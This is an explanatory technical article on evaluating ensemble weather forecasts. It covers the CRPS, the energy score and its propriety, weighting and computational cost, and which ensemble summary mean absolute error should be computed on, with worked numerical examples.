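# Energy score and mean absolute error in the evaluation of ensemble forecasts

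## What is an ensemble forecast, and what does it mean to score one?

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather forecasts, called members, for the same time that together sample the possible outcomes. Forecasters use ensembles because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small errors in the estimate of today's weather grow, and after some days a single forecast is a poor guide to which of several outcomes will follow. If 35 of 50 members predict rain in Vienna on Friday, the ensemble gives a probability of rain of roughly 70 per cent.

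The energy score and the mean absolute error (MAE) both evaluate an ensemble forecast against the weather that occurred. The energy score compares the whole ensemble with the outcome, for many places and variables at once. The MAE is the average distance between the outcome and one central value, usually the ensemble's median. Both are closely related to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates forecasts of a single variable.

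A forecast's lead time is the interval between its start and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts at midnight on Monday and describes midnight on Thursday has a lead time of 72 hours. Uncertainty grows with lead time, as explained in the *Forecaster User Guide* of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose ensemble is the usual benchmark for others. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. The storm tracks in its ensemble were widely spread seven days before landfall and close together one day before.

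### Where the members come from

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) forecasts the weather by approximately solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a grid. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It forecasts in steps of several hours, using the output of each step as the input to the next.

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes a physics-based ensemble of 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control, which runs to 15 days. The members start from different states. ECMWF estimates the current weather 50 times in parallel, adding random noise to the observations each time. These estimates do not capture all the uncertainty about the start, so ECMWF also adds perturbations built from singular vectors, the patterns that grow fastest over the first 48 hours. The members also differ in their physics, because random fields that change slowly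 during the run alter 27 elements in the formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as convection, cloud and radiation.

Perturbed starting states produce less spread between members when the network was trained to give one best forecast, because such a network maps nearby states to nearly identical outputs. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways around this. One is to train the network to turn random noise into plausible differences between members. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does this, with fresh Gaussian noise fed into the network's middle layers for every member at every six-hour step. Its members also start from the perturbed states of the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF put this model into operation on 1 July 2025, under the name AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025).

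GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion. For each 12-hour step, the network starts with a field of pure noise and refines it over repeated passes, guided by the two preceding weather states, into a plausible next state. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and each new run with new noise produces another ensemble member. Adamov and colleagues try a method that needs less computation. They take a trained model that produces a single forecast and randomly perturb its weights, the numbers set during training, without retraining it.

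### Observation, analysis and reanalysis

Scoring a forecast requires a record of what happened, called the verifying truth. Observations and analyses can both serve as this record. Observations are measurements from instruments such as station thermometers, weather balloons and satellites. They contain errors and leave large parts of the globe uncovered, gaps that an analysis fills. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation explains that an analysis combines the latest observations with a short-range forecast to give the best available estimate of the whole state at one moment, which is the starting point for the next forecast.

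A reanalysis is a long series of analyses of past weather, all made with one fixed version of the system, so that changes in the record come from the weather and the observing network, not from software upgrades. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis says that reanalyses usually have a lower resolution than current forecasts. ERA5, ECMWF's latest reanalysis, starts in 1940, and most global learned models train on it.

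An analysis is therefore partly a forecast, and it reflects the tendencies of the model that produced that forecast. When ECMWF prepared an upgrade of its physics-based system for May 2026, AIFS ENS performed worse from the new version's starting states than from the old version's. ECMWF therefore released a second version of AIFS ENS, tuned on data from the new system, on the same day as the upgrade (ECMWF, 2026). An analysis may also differ from the measured temperature. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson follow the forecasts for Troyes in the French heatwave of 30 April 2025 and plot the observed and analysed temperatures as separate symbols.

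### Calibration, sharpness and dispersion

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define two qualities of a probabilistic forecast. Calibration is statistical consistency between the forecast distributions and the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, which does not depend on the outcomes. In their view, the forecaster's goal is to make the distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

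Suppose an ensemble of nine members forecasts the noon temperature at a station every day. If the ensemble is calibrated, the true temperature behaves like a tenth member, as likely as any other to be the coldest or the warmest of the ten. It should therefore fall below all nine members on about one day in ten and above all nine on another one in ten, which puts it outside their range on about 20 days in 100. If it falls outside on 50 days, about equally often on the cold and warm sides, the ensemble is underdispersed, meaning that its spread is too small for its errors. If it falls outside on only four days, the ensemble is overdispersed. Fifty misses all on the cold side would indicate instead that the ensemble runs too warm. One day is not enough to identify any of these faults, because the true temperature falls outside the range of even a calibrated nine-member ensemble on one day in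 five.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Gneiting and Raftery mention a forecast for Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July that is a smoothed record of the maximums on past Fourths of July. It is calibrated by construction, but it stays the same whether a heatwave or a cold front is coming. An ensemble can add sharpness, which means a narrower range on days when the weather is predictable enough to allow one.

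A quick check compares the ensemble's standard deviation, or spread, with the root-mean-square error of its mean. The two should match on average in a large calibrated ensemble. Gneiting and Raftery compared them for a five-member numerical weather prediction ensemble at the University of Washington, using 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. Across 16,015 pairs of forecast and observation, the error was 3.30 millibars and the spread was 2.13. The ensemble was therefore underdispersed, which they consider typical because an ensemble captures only some of the sources of uncertainty.

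### Why a score must be proper

A scoring rule takes a forecast distribution and an outcome and returns one number. In what follows lower is better, although Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who issues the distribution P when outcomes in fact come from Q. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

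and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, motivate the definition with a tournament in which the score is a penalty. A forecaster who believes Q, and wants the smallest expected penalty, can do no better than to report Q. Under a strictly proper rule, any other report costs something.

It is surprisingly easy to write down a rule that lacks this property. Consider a score that adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the forecast's variance. It looks sensible, since it penalises both error and vagueness. Now let tomorrow's temperature be 0, 3 or 6 °C with equal probability, and let the forecaster know this. The honest forecast has mean 3 and variance 6. Its squared error is 9, 0 or 9, which averages 6, so the expected score is 12. A forecaster who pretends to be certain of 3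 °C has the same average squared error and no variance, and expects a score of 6. Hiding the uncertainty has halved the penalty. The numbers are not special: if the true distribution has mean m and variance s², a forecast with mean μ and variance v has expected score

$$(\mu-m)^2+s^2+v,$$

and the best choice of v is always zero.

Gneiting and Raftery showed the damage improper scores can do, using the University of Washington pressure forecasts. They replaced the five members with a normal distribution centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times that of the ensemble, and found the value of r that each of six scores rated best. Because the ensemble was too narrow, r should be above 1. The four proper scores gave values from 1.62, for the CRPS, to 2.41, for the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecast that gave the outcome a very low probability density. The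 two improper scores, the forecast density at the outcome and the forecast probability within one millibar of it, gave 0.05 and 0.02. Following either of these intuitively appealing scores would have removed nearly all the spread from an ensemble that already had too little.

The four proper scores also disagreed with each other. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best average score in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. No real ensemble issues the true distribution, so choosing a score still means deciding which faults matter.

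The guarantee also concerns the average score, since an overconfident forecast may score well by luck on any one day. Evaluators therefore average the score over many cases. They use the same cases for every competitor because some places and seasons are much easier to predict than others. They often report the result as a skill score, the fraction by which a forecast improves on a reference such as climatology. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. In one common case, the Brier score for yes-or-no events, the gain from misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

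### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel it is the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued variables. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the temperature is at most x, and let y be the outcome. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

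where the indicator **1**{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x the forecast gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, the event happens or does not, and the formula squares the difference. The integral adds up those squares over all thresholds.

An ensemble of M members gives each member probability 1/M, so F is a step function. For members 0, 3 and 6 °C and an outcome of 3 °C, the forecast probability is 1/3 and the indicator is 0 between 0 and 3 °C, while between 3 and 6 °C they are 2/3 and 1. The squared difference is 1/9 in both intervals. Each interval is 3 °C wide and so contributes 1/3 °C, which gives a CRPS of 0.667 °C.

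The second form has no integral in it:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. For an ensemble the first term is the mean member error, the average distance between a member and the outcome. The second is the spread term, half the average distance between two members. In the example the three members miss by 3, 0 and 3 degrees, so the mean member error is 2. For the spread term, scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation of a software library for such scores, averages over all M² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. (Fair scores, which correct for the size of the ensemble, change this average.) Here there are nine pairs: three have distance 0, four have distance 3 and two have distance 6. The total is 24, the average 2.667 and the spread term 1.333.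 Subtracting it from 2 gives 0.667 again.

The two formulas agree because they integrate the same quantity over all thresholds x. Let H be the indicator in the first formula. The distance between X and y is the length of the interval of thresholds between them, so the expected distance is the integral over x of the probability that x lies between them, which is F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H. Similarly, x lies between two independent draws from the forecast with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half of this from the first probability leaves F² − 2FH + H. Since H is always 0 or 1, H equals H², so the result is (F − H)².

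The spread term is what makes the score honest. On its own, the mean member error would be smallest, on average, for an ensemble with every member at the median of the true distribution, which is the same invitation to false certainty as before. To see the correction at work, return to the temperature that is 0, 3 or 6 °C with equal probability. The honest ensemble 0, 3, 6 scores 0.667 when the outcome is 3 and 1.667 when it is 0 or 6, an average of 1.333. Three members all at 3 °C score a perfect 0 on the lucky day and 3 on each of the others, an average of 2. More generally, if outcomes come from a distribution G and the forecaster issues F, the expected CRPS exceeds the best attainable value by

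$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

which is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

When all members agree on a single value x, as in the ensemble with every member at 3 °C, the distances between members are zero, so the spread term vanishes and the CRPS equals the absolute error, |x − y|. The CRPS also has the same unit as the forecast variable. A single forecast that misses by 2 °C can therefore be compared directly with an ensemble whose CRPS is 0.667 °C, and Gneiting and Raftery recommend the CRPS for such comparisons.

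The CRPS scores a forecast of one variable at one place and time. When Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble, they computed the CRPS separately for 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, averaging over the globe. These averages would not change if someone shuffled the members independently at every grid point, even though a member that was hot in Paris might no longer be hot in Reims. The energy score measures distances between whole vectors of values, so such shuffling can change it.

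## How does the energy score extend the CRPS to many variables at once?

To score several quantities jointly, an evaluator first lists them in a fixed order, as a vector. The list might hold tomorrow's noon temperature in Paris and in Reims, or the eastward and northward components of the wind at one airport. Each member then supplies one vector, and the outcome is another. The Euclidean distance between two vectors x and y with d components is Pythagoras' theorem applied to the differences:

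$$\|x-y\|=\sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2+\dots+(x_d-y_d)^2}.$$

The energy score is the second form of the CRPS with this distance in place of the absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|,$$

where X and X′ are again independent draws from F, and the two terms are again the mean member error and the spread term. If the vector has only one component, the root of the squared difference is the absolute difference, and the energy score is the CRPS.

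For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, averages replace the expectations. scoringrules' *Energy Score* gives the estimator as

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|x_m-y\|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|x_m-x_j\|.$$

As with the CRPS, the double sum runs over all M² ordered pairs.

The energy score grew out of work by the statistician Gábor Székely, who in the 1980s began to study distances between random samples by analogy with Newton's potential energy. Gneiting and Raftery built on his theory when they proposed the score in work published in a journal in 2007. Gneiting and colleagues then first applied it to wind in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008), where they evaluated the University of Washington ensemble's forecasts of surface wind vectors over the Pacific Northwest. Like the CRPS, the score has the same unit as the observed variable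 and can be used to compare single forecasts directly with ensembles. For a single forecast, it is the Euclidean distance between the forecast and the outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose the observed wind at a station is 3 m/s eastward and 4 m/s northward, a speed of 5 m/s. One ensemble has the members (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8), which are a calm, the correct wind, and a wind in the correct direction at twice the speed. A second ensemble has the same eastward values (0, 3 and 6) and the same northward values (0, 4 and 8), but pairs them differently.

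| | First ensemble | Re-paired ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Members | (0, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8) | (0, 4), (3, 8), (6, 0) |
| Distances from the outcome | 5, 0, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Mean member error | 3.333 | 4.000 |
| Distances between members | 5, 5, 10 | 5, 7.211, 8.544 |
| Spread term | 2.222 | 2.306 |
| **Energy score** | **1.111** | **1.694** |
| CRPS of the eastward component | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| CRPS of the northward component | 0.889 | 0.889 |

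In the spread term of the first ensemble, each of the three distances counts twice among the nine ordered pairs. The sum over all nine pairs is 40, so the average is 4.444 and half the average is 2.222. The re-pairing raises the energy score by about half but leaves each component's CRPS unchanged.

One outcome does not prove that the first ensemble is better. If the wind had been (0, 4), the re-paired ensemble would have scored 1.764 and the first one 2.515. But if the true wind is equally likely to be (0, 0), (3, 4) or (6, 8), the first ensemble matches the true distribution and scores 2.222 on average, against 3.111 for the re-paired one. The two ensembles still have the same average CRPS for each component, 1.333 for the eastward and 1.778 for the northward.

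### Why the energy score is strictly proper

Suppose outcomes Y come from a distribution G and the forecaster issues F. The expected score is then E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖. Had the forecaster issued G, the two terms would have been E‖Y − Y′‖ and half of the same quantity, which leaves ½E‖Y − Y′‖. The expected penalty for issuing F is the difference between these scores:

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|\Bigr).$$

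The bracketed expression is the square of the energy distance between F and G. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal, which is what strict propriety requires. In the wind example it is 2 × 5.417 − 4.612 − 4.444 = 1.778. Half of that is 0.889, the difference between 3.111 and 2.222.

The expression in brackets is never negative, though this is not obvious. For a single variable, half of it equals the integral of (F − G)², which is the excess in expected CRPS and cannot be negative. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this equality.

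Vectors reduce to this case by projection onto a direction. Each vector becomes a single number, which is how far it extends along that direction, such as the part of the wind that blows along a runway. The absolute difference between two such numbers depends on the direction, but its average over all directions is a fixed multiple of the Euclidean distance between the vectors. With two components, the multiple is 2/π, or about 0.64. All three terms in the brackets are therefore averages of one-dimensional terms, with the same multiple throughout, so the squared energy distance is an average of quantities that cannot be negative. *Density estimation using the perceptron* (2023) gives this "sliced" form and extends it to other exponents.

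The average is zero only if F and G have the same projection in every direction. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, all the projections of a distribution together determine it, so F and G must then be equal. Kanazawa (2025), in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, uses the same theorem to build forecasts by predicting many projections and reconstructing the joint distribution from them.

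Projection also explains why the re-pairing changed the energy score. Up to the constant, the score is the average CRPS over all directions, of which eastward and northward are only two. At right angles to the observed wind, the outcome and every member of the first ensemble have a crosswind of zero, so the CRPS is 0. The re-paired members have crosswinds of −2.4, −2.4 and 4.8 m/s, so the CRPS is 1.6.

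In practice nobody knows G. *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance* (2025) starts from the problem that a forecaster gets only one outcome at a time, which is too little to compute a distance between distributions. The energy score needs only that one outcome. The term E‖Y − Y′‖ does not depend on the forecast, so it cancels when an evaluator compares two ensembles on the same cases. Apart from sampling noise, the ensemble with the lower average score has the smaller average squared energy distance from the true distribution.

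According to *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, minimising the energy distance matches the mean more precisely than the second moment, which includes the variance. For a normal forecast of one variable, a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation increases the distance about twice as much as a standard deviation that is 10 per cent too large.

### The exponent and the choice of distance

Gneiting and Raftery define a whole family of energy scores, which raise the distances to a power β:

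$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|^\beta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^\beta,\qquad 0<\beta<2.$$

Every score in the family (0 < β < 2) is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite expected value of ‖X‖^β, but the score with β = 2 is not. In that case, the mean squared distance from the ensemble members to the outcome is the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the sum of the ensemble variances of all the components. Half the mean squared distance between members is the sum of those variances. Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves only the squared error of the mean, so every forecast with the correct mean gets the best possible expected score, whatever its spread.

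Small values of β suit heavy-tailed data, in which extremes are so frequent that the ordinary mean distance may be infinite. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeat this advice from Székely and Rizzo but call β = 1 the standard choice. *STIPP* (2026), a study of post-processing over the French Alps, also uses β = 1, so that the score reduces to the CRPS for a single variable. Only β = 1 keeps the score in the same unit as the data.

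The choice of distance matters more than the exponent. If distance is the sum of the components' absolute differences instead of the root of their summed squares, each expectation splits into one part per component, and the score equals the sum of the components' CRPS values. That sum is proper but not strictly proper, as the wind example showed. Using the largest difference in any component as the distance is worse, because under the conditions that Gneiting and Raftery give, the resulting score is proper for two components but improper for three or more.

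### The energy score and the average of pointwise CRPS values

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, describe averaging the CRPS across places as common practice for summarising a forecast that covers many of them. This average takes account only of the marginal distributions, which are the distributions of each component on its own. Kanazawa plots three sets of 300 points in the plane that have identical marginals but plainly different shapes. If each set were used as a forecast, the average CRPS would be the same for all three, whatever the outcome.

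That does not matter to a farmer who needs only the temperature in one field. But an electricity grid operator needs to know whether the wind will drop at ten wind farms at once, and the ten marginal distributions alone are not enough to determine this.

The average CRPS also depends on the choice of axes. In the wind example, it is 0.778 m/s for both ensembles when the components are eastward and northward. When the components are along and across the observed wind, it is 0.556 m/s for the first ensemble and 1.311 m/s for the re-paired one. The energy score is the same for either pair of axes, because rotating the forecast and outcome together leaves every distance unchanged.

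Apart from dependence, the two measures also differ in how they combine errors from different places. The average CRPS takes absolute differences at each place and then averages over places, whereas the energy score squares the differences, sums them over places and takes the root. Suppose two single forecasts give the temperature at 100 equally weighted places. One is wrong by 1 °C everywhere, and the other is exact at 99 places and wrong by 10 °C at the last. Their mean absolute errors are 1 °C and 0.1 °C, but both have an energy score of 1 °C if the squared differences are averaged over places before taking the root. An error concentrated in one region therefore counts for more in the energy score than in the average CRPS, even when dependence plays no part.

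The CRPS and the energy score often agree on real forecasts. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS on different scores and compared their eight-member ensembles for 2022. The versions had broadly similar skill outside the tropics and differed somewhat within them, and evaluating with the CRPS or the energy score led to consistent conclusions. Such agreement is weak evidence that the dependence structure is correct, since the energy score often changes only slightly when the correlations are wrong.

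### What to put in the vector

An energy score means little unless the reader knows what the vector contains. In *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, Leutbecher and Baran give two typical examples, one weather variable at several locations and a wind vector. Ziel and Berk consider a vector of successive time steps from a single series. Lang and colleagues use a vector of one variable over the whole globe at one lead time, and compute a separate score for each variable.

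The choice of what to include in one vector determines which kinds of dependence can affect the score. If an evaluator scores each variable separately, the temperature field of member 7 could be combined with the humidity field of member 12 without changing the scores, even though the combination may be physically absurd. If the evaluator scores each lead time separately, members could swap places from one day to the next, so that a storm jumps across the Atlantic overnight. Such faults affect the score only if both variables, or both days, are in the same vector.

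### Units and standardisation

When a vector combines different variables, their units affect the energy score. Suppose the vector contains temperature and geopotential at 500 hPa, a measure of how high one must rise for the pressure to fall to that level. A typical forecast might miss by 3 K and 500 m²/s², which gives a Euclidean distance of √(3² + 500²) = 500.009. Doubling the temperature error raises the distance only to 500.036. The score is still strictly proper, but in any finite set of forecasts it effectively measures only geopotential. A plain sum of CRPS values has a similar imbalance. Pic and colleagues cite work by Bolin and Wallin showing that such sums can give more emphasis to forecasts with larger scales.

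The remedy is to divide each component by a typical size, such as its standard deviation in the climate record, before computing distances. Pic and colleagues prove that a strictly proper score remains strictly proper if the evaluator applies the same one-to-one transformation to forecast and outcome. Dividing each component by a fixed positive number is such a transformation. The standardised score has no physical unit.

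The divisor must not come from the forecast being scored. Dividing a CRPS by the ensemble's own standard deviation, for example, would reward forecasts that are too wide. The expected ratio is 0.56 for an honest normal forecast, but it falls towards 0.23 as the forecaster widens the distribution without limit.

Standardising still involves a judgement about what matters. If an evaluator divides temperature at each location by the local standard deviation, errors in the tropics count for more, because temperature varies little there. A variable also counts for more if it has more components. If a vector contains temperature at 13 heights and a single surface pressure, temperature largely determines the score even after standardisation, unless the evaluator gives each height a smaller weight.

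### Area weights and weights on outcomes

Global fields need weights for another reason. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, the points crowd together towards the poles, and a cell at 60° covers only half the area of a cell at the equator. Lang and colleagues therefore use a weighted distance. For a difference d_g at each grid point g,

$$\|d\|_W=\sqrt{\sum_g \omega_g\,d_g^2},$$

where the weights ω_g reflect area and sum to one. This has the same effect as multiplying each component by the root of its weight, so strict propriety survives as long as every weight is positive. A weight of zero removes that place from the evaluation.

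Weights that sum to one also make scores comparable between grids. A uniform difference of 1 K gives an unweighted distance of 100 K on a grid of 10,000 points and 200 K on a grid of 40,000 points, but the weighted distance is 1 K on both. Anyone comparing energy scores from two publications should check which convention each one uses.

An evaluator may also want to emphasise certain outcomes, such as gales. The threshold-weighted energy score in the scoringrules library does this by transforming the forecast and the outcome before computing the ordinary score. It still scores every day, because scoring only the days on which a gale occurred would favour a forecaster who always predicts gales. The transformation might, for example, raise every wind speed below 15 m/s to 15 m/s. This removes all differences among lighter winds, so the score depends only on how strong the gales are and where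 they occur. The score remains proper but is no longer strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only in the lighter winds receive the same score.

### One global score or many local ones

A single energy score for the globe compares whole fields, so two neighbouring towns contribute very little to it. The alternative is to divide the map into patches, compute an energy score on each and average the results. Pic and colleagues describe the patched score as lying between the average CRPS, which it equals when each patch is a single grid point, and the global energy score, which it equals when one patch covers the whole map.

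Patches concentrate the evaluation on nearby places, where the weather is most strongly related, and this can make errors in those relations easier to detect. But a patched score may miss dependence over longer distances. If no patch contains both Lisbon and Warsaw, and the patches covering places in between don't determine how the two cities vary together, two forecasts can differ in that relation and still receive the same score. A patched score may therefore not be strictly proper. Adding the global energy score with any positive weight makes it strictly proper, since a weighted sum of proper scores is strictly proper if one of them is. Lang and colleagues take this approach in training, with a weight of 0.1 on the global score and overlapping neighbourhoods instead of patches.

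### Computing cost

The spread term takes most of the computation because it needs the distance between every pair of members. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) gives the computational complexity for M members and d components as on the order of dM². An ensemble of 50 has 1,225 distinct pairs, plus 50 distances to the outcome. On a global grid with a spacing of 0.25°, which has about 1.04 million points, that makes 1.3 billion squared differences for one variable at one lead time. A year of twice-daily forecasts takes nearly a trillion. Sorting the members at each point avoids the pairwise comparisons for the CRPS, but the energy score compares vectors, which have no such order.

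A faster estimator uses each member only once in the spread term. It pairs the first half of the ensemble with the second half, so 50 members need 25 distances instead of 1,225, and the number of operations falls to the order of dM. The estimate is noisier because it discards most of the pairs. For a forecast issued as a formula rather than an ensemble, the expectations usually have no closed form, as Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. The evaluator then draws a large random sample from the distribution and scores it like an ensemble.

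## What does mean absolute error measure, and on which forecast should it be computed?

For single-valued forecasts x₁ to x_n and outcomes y₁ to y_n, the MAE is

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-y_i|.$$

An ensemble supplies many values for each outcome, so the evaluator must reduce them to one before computing the error. That value should be the median for the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean for the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

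The expected absolute error is smallest when the forecast is the median of the outcome's distribution. Suppose a forecaster considers raising a temperature forecast by 0.1 °C. The absolute error falls by 0.1 °C if the outcome is higher and rises by 0.1 °C if it is lower, regardless of how far away the outcome is. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the average error as long as the outcome is more likely to lie above the forecast than below it, which stops being true at the median. The change in squared error does depend on the distance to the outcome. If the outcome has mean m and variance s², a forecast x has an expected squared error of (x − m)² + s², which is smallest at x = m.

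Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, puts this in general terms. Let T(F) be some feature of the distribution F, such as its median. A scoring function S(x, y) is consistent for T if

$$\mathbb{E}_F\,S(T(F),Y)\le \mathbb{E}_F\,S(x,Y)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } F,$$

and strictly consistent if only T(F) reaches the minimum. Absolute error is strictly consistent for the median and squared error for the mean, provided that the expectations are finite. Gneiting also proves that a consistent scoring function becomes a proper scoring rule when the evaluator applies it to the matching feature of a forecast distribution. The absolute error of the ensemble median is therefore proper. It is not strictly proper, because many distributions share a median.

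### What a mismatch costs

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, show the effect in a simulation. They drew 10,000 weather states and, for each state, drew an outcome from a gamma distribution whose parameters depend on the state. The gamma distribution has a long right tail. Several forecasters knew the state and the exact distribution, but each issued a different summary of that distribution.

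| Forecast issued | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Median | **5.00** | 7.75 |
| Mean | 5.09 | **7.58** |
| 90 per cent quantile | 9.79 | 12.46 |

All three forecasts contain the same information, since each is an increasing function of the state. Potential CRPS, which scores each forecast after recalibrating it, was 3.52 for all three. The median and the mean differ by only about 2 per cent on either measure, but that is enough to change the ranking when forecasts have similar scores.

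When the outcome's distribution has heavier tails, a constant forecast can even have a lower MAE than the exact mean. In an earlier simulation by Gneiting, a statistician knew how a volatile asset price was generated and forecast its exact mean, while a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days the pessimist's MAE was 0.96 and the statistician's was 0.97. The statistician's MAE would have been 0.86 if they had forecast the median. Daily rainfall is skewed in a similar way, and so is wind speed to a lesser degree. For temperature the mean and median are often close, so the choice between them matters less.

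### Three quantities called MAE

Publications use "mean absolute error" for at least three quantities. The first is the error of the ensemble median, which *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026), a medical study, reports beside the CRPS. The second is the error of the ensemble mean, used in *IRENE* (2026), on short-range rainfall forecasts over Italy, and *Double-Diffusion* (2025), on urban sensor networks. The third is the mean member error, which is the first term of the CRPS. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) describes this term as the mean absolute error between the members and the observation.

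Other labels, such as "skill", are also ambiguous. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (Yang, Briant and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill" for the mean member error, while *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the RMSE of the ensemble mean.

These quantities can rank two ensembles differently. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, tomorrow's rainfall is 0 mm with a probability of 60 per cent and 10 mm with a probability of 40 per cent. An honest ensemble has six dry members and four with 10 mm. A drizzle ensemble has 1 mm in all ten members. Averaged over many such days, their scores in millimetres are:

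| | Honest ensemble | Drizzle ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MAE of the ensemble median | **4.0** | 4.2 |
| MAE of the ensemble mean | 4.8 | **4.2** |
| Mean member error | 4.8 | **4.2** |
| CRPS | **2.4** | 4.2 |

The honest ensemble has the correct mean, 4 mm, but gets a worse MAE because of it. The MAE of the ensemble mean is therefore not a proper score when the distribution is skewed. The RMSE of the ensemble mean ranks the two correctly, at 4.9 mm for the honest ensemble and 5.7 mm for the drizzle ensemble.

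The habit of scoring the ensemble mean may come from the RMSE, long the usual measure in meteorology. By Gneiting's count, 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review* in 2008 used squared error and eight used absolute error. Bonev and colleagues turn any metric for single forecasts into an ensemble metric by applying it to the ensemble mean. This suits squared error but not absolute error. One reasonable argument for using the mean with absolute error is that, if the distribution is symmetric, the mean of a small ensemble is a steadier estimate of the centre than its median. But the gain is small, since with ten members from a normal distribution the median's MAE is only about 2 per cent higher than the mean's.

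Even when nothing is skewed, the mean member error can also rank forecasts differently from the MAE of the median or mean. Suppose the members of a large calibrated ensemble and the outcome scatter normally around the same centre, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The average size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the centre misses by 0.80 °C on average. The difference between a member and the outcome has a standard deviation of √2 °C, because both scatter. The mean member error is therefore 2/√π, or 1.13 °C, a formula that *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) derives for the distance between two members. A rival that issues a single forecast with normal errors of standard deviation 1.2 °C has an MAE of 0.96 °C under all three versions. The ensemble therefore beats the rival if the evaluator scores its median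 or mean, but loses on mean member error, although its CRPS is only 0.56 °C.

The same split occurs in RMSE for real models. Adamov and colleagues perturbed the weights of four learned models to make ten-member ensembles, then compared them with the unperturbed models over four start dates. At ten days, the RMSE of a single perturbed member was 3 to 13 per cent higher than the original model's, while that of the ensemble mean was 15 to 22 per cent lower. Whether the error rose or fell therefore depends on whether it is computed on a single member or on the ensemble mean.

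### Why blurred forecasts score well

Members of an ensemble put small features, such as a rain band, in different places, so taking the mean or median at every grid point smooths these features or removes them. The result does not look like a real weather map, but it has a low error, because a sharp feature in the wrong place adds error both where it was forecast and where it actually occurred.

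*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates this double penalty for a wave of amplitude A and wavenumber ℓ that the forecast displaces by an angle Δθ. The mean squared error is

$$A^2\bigl[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)\bigr].$$

A forecast that omits the wave has a mean squared error of A²/2, so omitting it is better than misplacing it once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. The same threshold applies to mean absolute error. A displacement of 50 km is trivial for a planetary wave but far beyond the threshold for a line of thunderstorms.

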